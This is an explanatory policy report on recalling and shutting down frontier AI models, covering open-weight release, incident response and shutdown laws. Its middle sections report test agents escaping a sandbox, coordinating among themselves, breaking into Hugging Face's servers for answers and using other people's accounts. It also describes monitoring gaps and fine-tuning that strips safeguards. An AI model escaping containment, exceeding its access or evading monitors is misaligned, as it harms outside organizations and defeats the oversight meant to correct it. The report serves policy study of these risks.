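Published models also change as they spread. Users fine-tune them, compress them to run on cheaper machines and merge them with other models. According to Casper and colleagues, there are thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable their safeguards. Anyone recalling the original model would also need to decide which modified versions to recall.

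Researchers have found ways to trace some of these descendants. A developer can build a watermark into the weights, such as a faint pattern in the numbers or an unusual response to a secret prompt. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights statistically to judge whether one came from the other, and have reconstructed family trees of models this way. A hosting site could use these tools to find altered copies under new names. But Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat the tools with some effort, and no tool can examine an unknown copy on a private computer.

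Publishing a corrected version of a model with an accidental flaw works somewhat like a car recall. A hospital whose open-weight model misreads drug doses will probably install the new version if it hears about it, but the developer can't force it to. When the danger is misuse, the people who want to misuse the model are the least likely to give up the old version.

### Partial substitutes

Bengio and colleagues found that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined users can still get it from somebody who saved or reposted it. Even a one-day delay in removing a model with 3 million downloads a month would be very long, because it would allow about 100,000 more downloads. The number of people with new copies would be smaller, since automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. Sites also struggle to identify which of their many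 models break the rules.

Revoking the license has even less effect on people who intend harm. It might persuade a law-abiding company to stop using a model, if the license allows revocation. The MIT license, under which Z.ai published its model GLM-5.2, has no clause for withdrawing permission. Tse and colleagues point out that restrictions also get lost because people who repost altered models do not reliably keep the original terms.

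Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it by releasing the model in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own service. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, Z.ai could still have halted the model or rolled it back. Staging gives people time to find problems, but it can't reveal a danger that appears a year after publication.

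A developer could keep a few of a model's layers on its own servers, so that a user's copy would not work without them. The two parts would then have to exchange data constantly, which would make the model slow. Another method lets a model run while encrypted, but Casper and colleagues found that it is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the roughly 120 billion in gpt-oss-120b.

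Limits on large-scale hosting look more promising. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers and considerable expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues think the danger of deliberate misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups. If the main cloud companies refused to run a recalled model, many people with a copy would have nowhere to use it at scale. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), firms that provide access to models are often the best placed to act. But a cloud company may not know which model a customer is running on rented machines, and groups with their own hardware don't need a cloud company. Compression also lets a model run on cheaper machines, often with some loss of quality.

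### Models that resist harmful changes

If nobody can recall a published model, its developer can try to make it less useful to criminals. But most safety training is easy to undo. An attacker fine-tunes the model on examples of the behavior it is supposed to refuse, and it stops refusing.

The best results so far come from removing dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to later fine-tuning on the subject as models protected after training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

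Filtering has limits. The filtered model could still answer questions about the subject when given the relevant text, and OpenAI researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering also seems poorly suited to computer security, where attack and defense use much of the same knowledge.

Methods that try to remove knowledge from a trained model have done worse. Their inventors often report that a model withstands fine-tuning on thousands of hostile examples, but when other researchers attack these defenses, even the best withstand only several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. More recently, researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to a removable part of the model, which the developer could leave out of the published version. Tse and colleagues report that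 this has worked only at small scale.

All of these methods are preventive. They may reduce the need for a recall, but they would give a developer no control over a model that proved dangerous in a way nobody had anticipated.

### Would a recall requirement ban open-weight models?

No developer could show that it can recover or disable every copy of an open-weight model, so a rule requiring this would, taken literally, ban the open-weight release of any model it covered. An article in Just Security argues that even making developers check who their users are would destroy the core of open access, and recall would require far more than that.

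Exempting open-weight models would create a different problem, because a developer that found the rule burdensome could escape it by publishing its weights. Only companies that host their models would have to prove they could stop them, even though companies that publish their weights give up all control.

Most serious proposals fall between a ban on open-weight models and an exemption for them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep only the most capable tier of models closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would make openness depend on demonstrated safety and the context of each release. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open-weight developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed, and the chipmaker Nvidia have opposite business models, but both oppose blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's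 *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

American law may add a further obstacle. It is unclear whether weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections even if they don't.

### The case for open weights

Open weights let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings and repeat a developer's experiments, which they can't do through a company's website. They also let smaller companies compete without spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, people adapt models to languages that the large developers neglect, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

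The July attack on Hugging Face showed how open weights can help defenders. The company's security staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial hosted models, according to Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the evidence from leaving the company. Closed-model developers could fix this problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted model, but they would have to arrange this before an attack.

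A business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also has a backup that nobody can withdraw. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline would not have affected such a business. This makes the business more resilient, but it also makes the model impossible to recall.

Defenders of open release also argue that a new open-weight model often adds little risk to what already exists. OpenAI's own tests support this argument in one case. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Withholding gpt-oss would therefore have done little to keep this knowledge from anyone willing to download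 one of those models.

The argument is weaker when applied to a long series of releases. If each of 20 models adds 2% to the existing risk, the total rises by almost half, even though each release looks harmless compared with the one before. The best models in OpenAI's comparison were within five points of its estimate of human experts' performance, so another model could add little risk to a total that was already worrying.

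### The case for stronger evidence before release

A developer that withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but it cannot recall them once others have copied them. Waiting six months deprives users of six months of benefits, while the harm from publishing a dangerous model may continue for as long as people find the model useful. This difference justifies asking for more evidence before an open release than before a hosted one, even for the same model.

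Tse and colleagues accept this, although one of the two organizations behind their framework publishes open-weight models. They recommend setting a lower danger threshold for a capability when the weights will be public, and judging a model by what a skilled group could make it do after fine-tuning. If a model crosses one of their red lines, its developer should suspend the release. If the danger becomes clear only after release, the only measures left in the framework are those that hosting sites, users and society at large can take.

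Developers can run such tests today. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful uses and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. But Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. The tests are also imperfect, since an attacker may find a better method than the evaluators did. A regulator could still reasonably require them, and a developer could pass them without pretending that it could recall the weights.

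### Chinese models and the reach of a US rule

The best open-weight models are Chinese. The Singapore Consensus estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models as a group were 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. A US rule could restrict American developers, hosting sites and cloud companies, but it could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights on a Chinese site.

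According to Lawfare, the measures American officials considered in 2026 included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. According to a second article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models.

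That is a good argument against stopping American companies from publishing models no more capable than the Chinese ones already available. It is much weaker for a frontier model, because publishing it could give everyone abilities they would otherwise not have for another 3 to 12 months. Defenders could use that time to fix the vulnerabilities such a model would find. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 also shows that at least one leading Chinese developer is willing to test before it publishes, though it did so voluntarily and no American regulator could have required it.

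## Incident response: detecting a failure and acting in time

A developer can halt a model, roll it back or cut off a theft of its weights only after someone has noticed a problem and decided to act. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was slower to notice the attack than to start responding. The alert that led its staff to the first break-in came eight days after it happened, and they began stopping the tests responsible the same day.

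### A plan borrowed from computer security

O'Brien and colleagues proposed an incident response plan for frontier models in 2023, when there was very little public work on what a developer should do about a dangerous model already in use. They adapted a routine from computer security, which has four stages:

- **Preparation:** The developer works out what could go wrong, decides which signs should trigger a response, builds the tools, settles who may use them, and agrees on fallbacks with customers.
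- **Monitoring and analysis:** Staff continuously collect data on how the model behaves and how people use it, look for anomalies, and pass worrying cases to someone who can decide.
- **Execution:** That person chooses a restriction, from blocking one user to a full shutdown. Staff apply it, tell customers and the authorities, and start the fallbacks.
- **Recovery and follow-up:** The developer repairs the model, restores service, reviews what happened, and uses the lessons to prepare better.

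Responding quickly depends largely on preparation. An engineer who spots a problem at night should already know who can authorize withdrawing a product from paying customers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a permanent team with thresholds for action set in advance, modeled on security operations centers, whose staff typically monitor an organization's systems around the clock.

OpenAI has since adopted much of this, though it may have taken the ideas directly from computer security. Its AI Safety Incident Response Plan sets standard steps for sorting, investigating and reporting incidents, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. An automated monitor, an employee or a user can flag an incident. A response team then assesses its cause, scope and impact, and works to contain the failure.

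O'Brien and colleagues wrote their plan for models already in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also applies mainly to models deployed externally, and covers internal deployment only in some cases. The four stages in O'Brien and colleagues' plan suit research just as well, where both of OpenAI's serious incidents in 2026 began.

### Where the time goes

Three delays determine how long a failure continues before someone contains it:

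Time until containment = time to detect + time to decide + time to execute

If harm builds up at a steady rate, the total is that rate multiplied by the time until the failure is stopped. Suppose staff take two days to notice a failure, an hour to decide what to do, and 35 seconds to shut the system down. The first two figures are invented, and the third is the most time that OpenAI's halt for research jobs should need.

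| Step | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 days | 97.94% |
| Decide | 1 hour | 2.04% |
| Execute | 35 seconds | 0.02% |

Noticing the failure after one day instead of two would save 24 hours, while making this switch instantaneous would save 35 seconds.

Early detection matters even more when the harm accelerates. If an agent doubles the number of machines it controls every 12 hours, stopping it a day sooner leaves it with a quarter as many. But a fast response helps little when the harm is done almost immediately. If an agent publishes a hospital's patient records in its first minute, stopping it in the second minute won't make them private again.

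Deciding whether to act takes time because many alarms are false. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent runs a day, of which ten are dangerous. It catches all ten, but also flags one in a thousand harmless runs. Staff receive about 1,010 alarms, and only about 1% are real. At half an hour each, checking them all would take 505 hours, a full day's work for more than 60 people. Staff who had already checked 99 false alarms would tend to assume the next one was false too.

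A developer can reduce this burden by sending only the most serious alarms to people and using other models to sort the rest. It can also choose a first response that causes little disruption, such as pausing one research job for an hour, so that staff can act before they are sure the alarm is real.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of a test in which OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the test in a sandbox without direct internet access and turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

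The 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks left the sandbox, exchanged messages with one another, and searched other companies' computers for the answers. They broke into Hugging Face because it was likely to have them.

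About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of its code, along with passwords, keys and a limited amount of internal data. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

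OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security alert, which they traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
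| July 5 | Agents had taken over an internal service, which had crashed the day before | Took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses, and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's public announcement of an attack | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own network | Began stopping the tests and investigating |

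If staff had stopped the test on June 27 and allowed no similar tests until they understood what the agents were doing, the attack two weeks later would probably not have happened. The same models might have caused trouble in another test, but OpenAI would have been watching for it.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems. Software that uses AI to sort security warnings flagged the intrusion. The last recorded action in the attack came on July 13, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It didn't know whose models were responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16.

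The two companies linked their findings on July 20. OpenAI's investigators contacted Hugging Face after finding its credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. It also told the supplier of the software whose flaws the agents had exploited, briefed a safety committee of its board, and began notifying the owners of other services where agents had used people's accounts.

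OpenAI received its alert on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The halt protected OpenAI's own network, where agents were still gaining access, but came too late to reduce the harm to Hugging Face. The attack might have lasted much longer against a victim with a weaker security team.

OpenAI also took longer to shut down the models than to stop the tests. On July 23 it reported that it had ended all work involving the main model's family and locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and inference of the main model and the models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which staff had only just identified. Even a fast shutdown mechanism can miss a version that staff don't know is running, so preparation includes keeping an accurate list of models in use.

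### Why the warnings did not lead to a halt

Different teams at OpenAI knew about different parts of the problem. One team had seen the agents' odd behavior in May. In July, the people handling what looked like a security fault fixed it and restarted the tests. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the attack itself mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to unintended means to solve hard tasks. Fixing one weakness was a reasonable response to a security fault, but the persistent agents found another.

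OpenAI also had not switched on its AI monitors for these tests, although it already used them to read the reasoning of many models in training. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning. But the company had improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so the result may overstate how well they would catch an unfamiliar failure. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on an alert on June 27.

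### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models whenever it trains or tests them with tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm, and the test stops if they can't. Before this rule, in June, the test kept running while staff were unsure.

If OpenAI meets both targets and its halt works, a serious failure should last little more than an hour. That is much better than eight days, but it is still long enough for a serious theft. Hugging Face recorded roughly 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour, and far more at the busiest times.

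The company is also writing clearer rules on which behavior staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. It is building a system that will end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and it wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

Constantin reported that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs. A training run that would otherwise require $100 million of computing would cost about $120 million. Competitors that skip the monitoring could train more cheaply, so some developers may not adopt it voluntarily.

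OpenAI's new system faced a real failure within a month, on September 20, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot and the automatic shutdown did not work. The response took this long, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*:

| Stage on September 20 | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Up to 15 minutes | 9% |
| Acknowledge the alert | 3 minutes | 2% |
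| Decide and stop the run | About 2.5 hours | 89% |

In this case, almost all of the delay came after detection. Improving one stage can expose a weakness in the next, so a developer needs to measure every stage.

The September failure did little harm. OpenAI still paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers, 日本時事新聞 reported. It also abandoned its training of the model involved and planned a new run.

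### Incidents that came to light late

Other organizations took much longer to learn that AI agents had entered their systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website. The authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records.

TechSpot reported that Anthropic has also admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. Models from two leading developers have therefore attacked outsiders during testing, which makes it hard to blame the July attack on one company's carelessness.

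OpenAI found some of its cases by looking back through old records. Its July updates (OpenAI, 2026) described a small number of instances where models had used other people's accounts, some in tests unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. Such searches are valuable, but nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered. A developer that searches harder will report more incidents and may look worse than one that doesn't search at all.

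The affected organization needs to hear about a failure quickly, whatever the law requires developers to tell regulators, because it may be the only one able to limit the harm. It can change its passwords, close the weakness and warn its users. The Australian authorities could not do any of this for about three months.

OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, 日本時事新聞 reported. If people disagree, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides. This protects against one manager suppressing a report, though company employees still make the decision.

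### Plans and rehearsals

A published response plan is weak evidence that a company can respond. OpenAI had an incident response plan in July, since it described its later changes as strengthening the existing one. That plan did not lead anyone to stop the June test. Oil companies also had spill plans before the Macondo blowout.

Rehearsals provide better evidence. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on an AI security incident. More than 50 people from government and industry spent four hours talking through their response. A discussion like this can reveal that two organizations each expect the other to act first, but not how quickly an engineer would notice a misbehaving model or whether the engineer could stop it.

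OpenAI continually tests its sandboxes by having its strongest models try to break out, according to 日本時事新聞. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated checks that its controls still work. These measures test the technology well, but they don't show whether the person on call would stop a valuable training run outside working hours.

A fuller drill would test the people as well. A small group inside the company could plant harmless but suspicious behavior in a real research job without warning the responders, then time how long they took to notice it, decide what to do and halt the job. Some drills should fall on weekends, because the attack on Hugging Face spread over one. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Other drills should involve a cloud company or an outside organization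 that the developer would have to warn.

Such drills would be far cheaper than taking a 100-ton capping stack out to sea, so a developer could run many more. A response system that failed 14% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing 20 drills in a row, so 20 straight passes would suggest a lower failure rate. Passing 100 in a row would be similar evidence that the rate was below 3%. Regulators in the Gulf have had only four full-scale drills to learn from. The AI drills would still be a better test of familiar failures than of new ones, because their designers can only plant behavior they have thought of.

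OpenAI wants developers to produce safety documents before they continue frontier training. These would cover operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents as well as technical safeguards. Drill results would fit in them too, especially the failures and how developers fixed them.

### Independent investigations

The last of the four stages, follow-up, depends on finding out why a failure happened. After the July attack, OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, outside organizations that study AI risks, work at its offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI redacted parts of their report, but the investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

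This was more scrutiny than a purely internal review would have provided. But six days is a short time to investigate an incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the company under investigation had permitted the review.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need access to a model's training data to search for how often it had behaved similarly before. In a deeper investigation, they would remove parts of the data and observe how the model's behavior changed.

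These methods could help a developer determine whether closing the weakness is enough or whether it needs to change how it trains the model, which it cannot determine from a list of events. Without knowing this, a company may block the most recent route out of the sandbox and restart a model that will look for another, as OpenAI did in early July.

### Does AI have shared responders?

AI has no close equivalent to the two organizations that hold containment equipment for oil companies in the Gulf. When OpenAI needed help in July, it hired the security company CrowdStrike and invited METR and Redwood. Hugging Face brought in its own forensic specialists. These arrangements worked reasonably well for two prominent companies, but a small business that discovered hundreds of unfamiliar agents in its network might struggle to find similar help.

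The closest existing body to an on-call team of trained responders may be the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, which is different from having responders on call. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested informing the Forum and CISA when a developer restricts a dangerous model. They also wanted developers, regulators and standards bodies to agree on a common approach to incidents, with secure communication channels.

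A shared AI response body could not work exactly like the shared capping stacks that oil companies can borrow and lower onto their own wells. The switch for an AI model is part of the developer's own systems, and giving outsiders access to every developer's switch would create an attractive target for attackers. The body would be more useful for tasks such as investigating attacks, running drills, and keeping current contact details for developers and cloud companies.

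It could also keep a capable model ready for analyzing attacks. Hugging Face had trouble with commercial models in July and now advises other companies to prepare a model in advance. Large companies can do this themselves, but many small ones would be better off sharing a model.

The greatest benefit might be matching victims' evidence with developers' records faster. Hugging Face could investigate the stolen credentials and traces of the attacker, while OpenAI had records of its agents' actions. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and the discovery that the two companies were investigating the same attack. If victims could send such traces to a trusted group, and every major developer had to search its records for a match within hours, a developer might learn that its own model was involved while there was still time to stop it.

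OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should require developers, model hosts, and the businesses and people that use models to secure the systems they control. That would help each of them prepare, but the July attack crossed several companies' systems, and each company could see only part of it.

Developers have some reasons not to pool their incident response. They would have to reveal embarrassing failures to competitors. The largest can afford their own teams, so they would gain less than smaller firms. Cooperation between rivals also carries legal risk. TechSpot reported that the companies' support for slowing AI development had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A group that handled only emergencies, and never discussed prices or release dates, would probably be easier to defend.

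Like those in the Gulf, shared responders could also get more calls for help at once than they can handle. If agents from several developers exploited the same flaw in widely used software, all of those developers and their victims might need help on the same day.

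## What the rules require, and what would count as proof

No law in the United States or the European Union yet requires AI developers to show, before releasing a model, that they can shut it down. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In November 2026, a panel advising him recommended that developers demonstrate that they can shut a model down.

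The main laws and proposals stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Form | Evidence of a working shutdown before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Introduced | Standing duty and power to order | None |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Precondition for training | The developer had to have the ability, but needed no official's approval |
| SB 53, California | In force | Standing duty | None |
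| California panel's recommendations | Not yet a bill | Could become all three | A demonstration, with details undecided |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Standing duty | None |
| AI Act, European Union | In force | Standing duty and power to order | None |
| US voluntary framework | In use | None, because companies may decline | None |
| US export-control order, June 2026 | Over | Power to order | None |

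### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Lieu introduced his bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. It would apply to a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, offers the system to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Because the revenue test looks back a year, a company that earned nothing in 2026 and launched a very powerful model in January 2027 would escape the law until 2028. A developer that only publishes weights for download would probably escape it too, since a download is unlikely to count as a hosted service. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward, and could use those updates to close these gaps.

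The duty might apply to models a company never sells. Once a company qualifies as a covered entity because of its products, the bill's wording covers "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an expensive research model.

The U.S. House bill would require each company to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring more gradual measures, such as throttling, disabling one capability, or moving work to a backup or an earlier version, but could decide against all of them. A company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve the weights and the system's operating records, because investigators would need them. The bill doesn't require the company to recall the weights.

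The Secretary would have 90 days to write the binding rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a model down. Companies could therefore be legally required to maintain a shutdown switch for three months before the government published any guidance on what makes a good one.

An order can come only after the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would qualify:

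- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

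Only the second item on the list requires harm, so the Secretary could sometimes act before any occurs. But the list is poorly suited to misuse that hasn't yet hurt anyone. When Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, nobody had died and the model had not pursued a goal of its own. The Secretary probably could not have ordered a withdrawal under this bill, although the government achieved one that month by other means.

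All four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The exclusion is sensible, because a developer that had to report every bad test result would have a reason to test less. But it is unclear whether the exclusion covers the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a structured test when they attacked, so OpenAI could have argued that the law did not apply. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Lawmakers could settle this by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

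A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no limit, in minutes or hours, on how long the shutdown may take.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A year of the smaller fine would total $730 million, more than a company that only just meets the revenue threshold earned from the technology. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the smaller fine would cost it about 1.5% of its revenue and the larger one about 15%. Paying the larger fine might still cost that company less than withdrawing its main product.

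The bill doesn't require a company to test its shutdown switch before release. The Secretary must verify a shutdown through an audit, an inspection or similar means, but only after ordering the shutdown and hearing from the company that it has complied. The Secretary could investigate earlier and subpoena documents, but the bill doesn't require this.

Another clause weakens the incentive to test. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The 30 days start only when the company finds a fault, so a company that never tests its switch has no deadline. Requiring regular tests would solve this by making companies look for faults.

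### Other federal measures

The FRONTIER Act, a broader House bill on the most capable models, might also address part of this. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on "model containment" after the July attack. This probably means sandboxing, since the attack began with an escape from a test environment. Better sandboxing rules would be useful, but they would not show whether a developer could withdraw a model from its customers.

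In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Thirty days would be long enough to test what a model can do and run a shutdown drill, but a company that failed or refused the drill could still legally release the model.

The Commerce Department's export-control order that month was much more forceful. It led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and an analysis in Lawfare called the resulting system de facto licensing. The department used a law about who may receive sensitive technology, so unlike the Secretary under H.R. 9917, it did not have to find that an incident had occurred. The order targeted only foreign nationals, but the withdrawal cut off every user. A government that wants to give precise orders needs to find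 out beforehand which precise actions a company can take.

### California's attempts

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer to have a written safety and security protocol and the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all modified versions that the developer controlled. It did not include copies outside the developer's control, which developers of open-weight models would have been unable to shut down.

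The shutdown requirement was a precondition for training, but a weaker one than the precondition for drilling. An oil company must wait for a regulator to approve its containment plan, whereas an AI developer could have started training as soon as it believed its own shutdown mechanism worked. The bill also required annual outside audits, though these would have come later.

After the veto, California took a lighter approach with SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, a stage that many proposals ignore. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California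 State Assembly (2025).

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53, explains that the law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives the government ways to check what they report. The study defends this approach as a way to gather evidence when acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. The drawback for containment is that each developer decides how much to say about shutting a model down, so a company could comply by writing a paragraph about shutdown without ever having practiced one.

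In September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* asked for advice by November 16 on whether the state could require a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organization verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. Independent verification would improve on SB 1047, which would have let a developer launch with a switch that nobody else had tested. The order also asked about placing outside verifiers permanently in developers' offices.

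California has few such verifiers so far. The order gives the state until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for approving them. A law that required independent verification before then would depend on organizations that the state had not yet approved. The oil industry raised the same problem about inspectors in 2015.

The panel's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on November 18, recommends that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

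Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut a model down, and the state's power would apply when a company refused to act, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The panel would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. California legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

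Much depends on whether the legislature would accept a document as enough to "demonstrate" containment, as the Gulf drilling rule mostly does, or require a test. It would also need to decide when the state may intervene. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that an emergency law needs to settle what evidence justifies a shutdown, who may order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. That criticism is fair, because officials might have to use the power within an hour.

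### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul and the legislature removed that ban in later amendments. The ban would have set a precondition for release, based on a model's overall danger rather than specifically on containment.

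The European Union has the broadest power to give developers orders. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even without an order, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

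For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A developer that hosts its own model can do this. For an open-weight model, the Commission could get the developer to stop offering downloads, but it could not retrieve the copies people already have. European law does not require a developer to show before release whether it could recall its model, although for most models the answer is obvious.

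### Forms of evidence

A legislature that wants proof of containment can ask for several kinds, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
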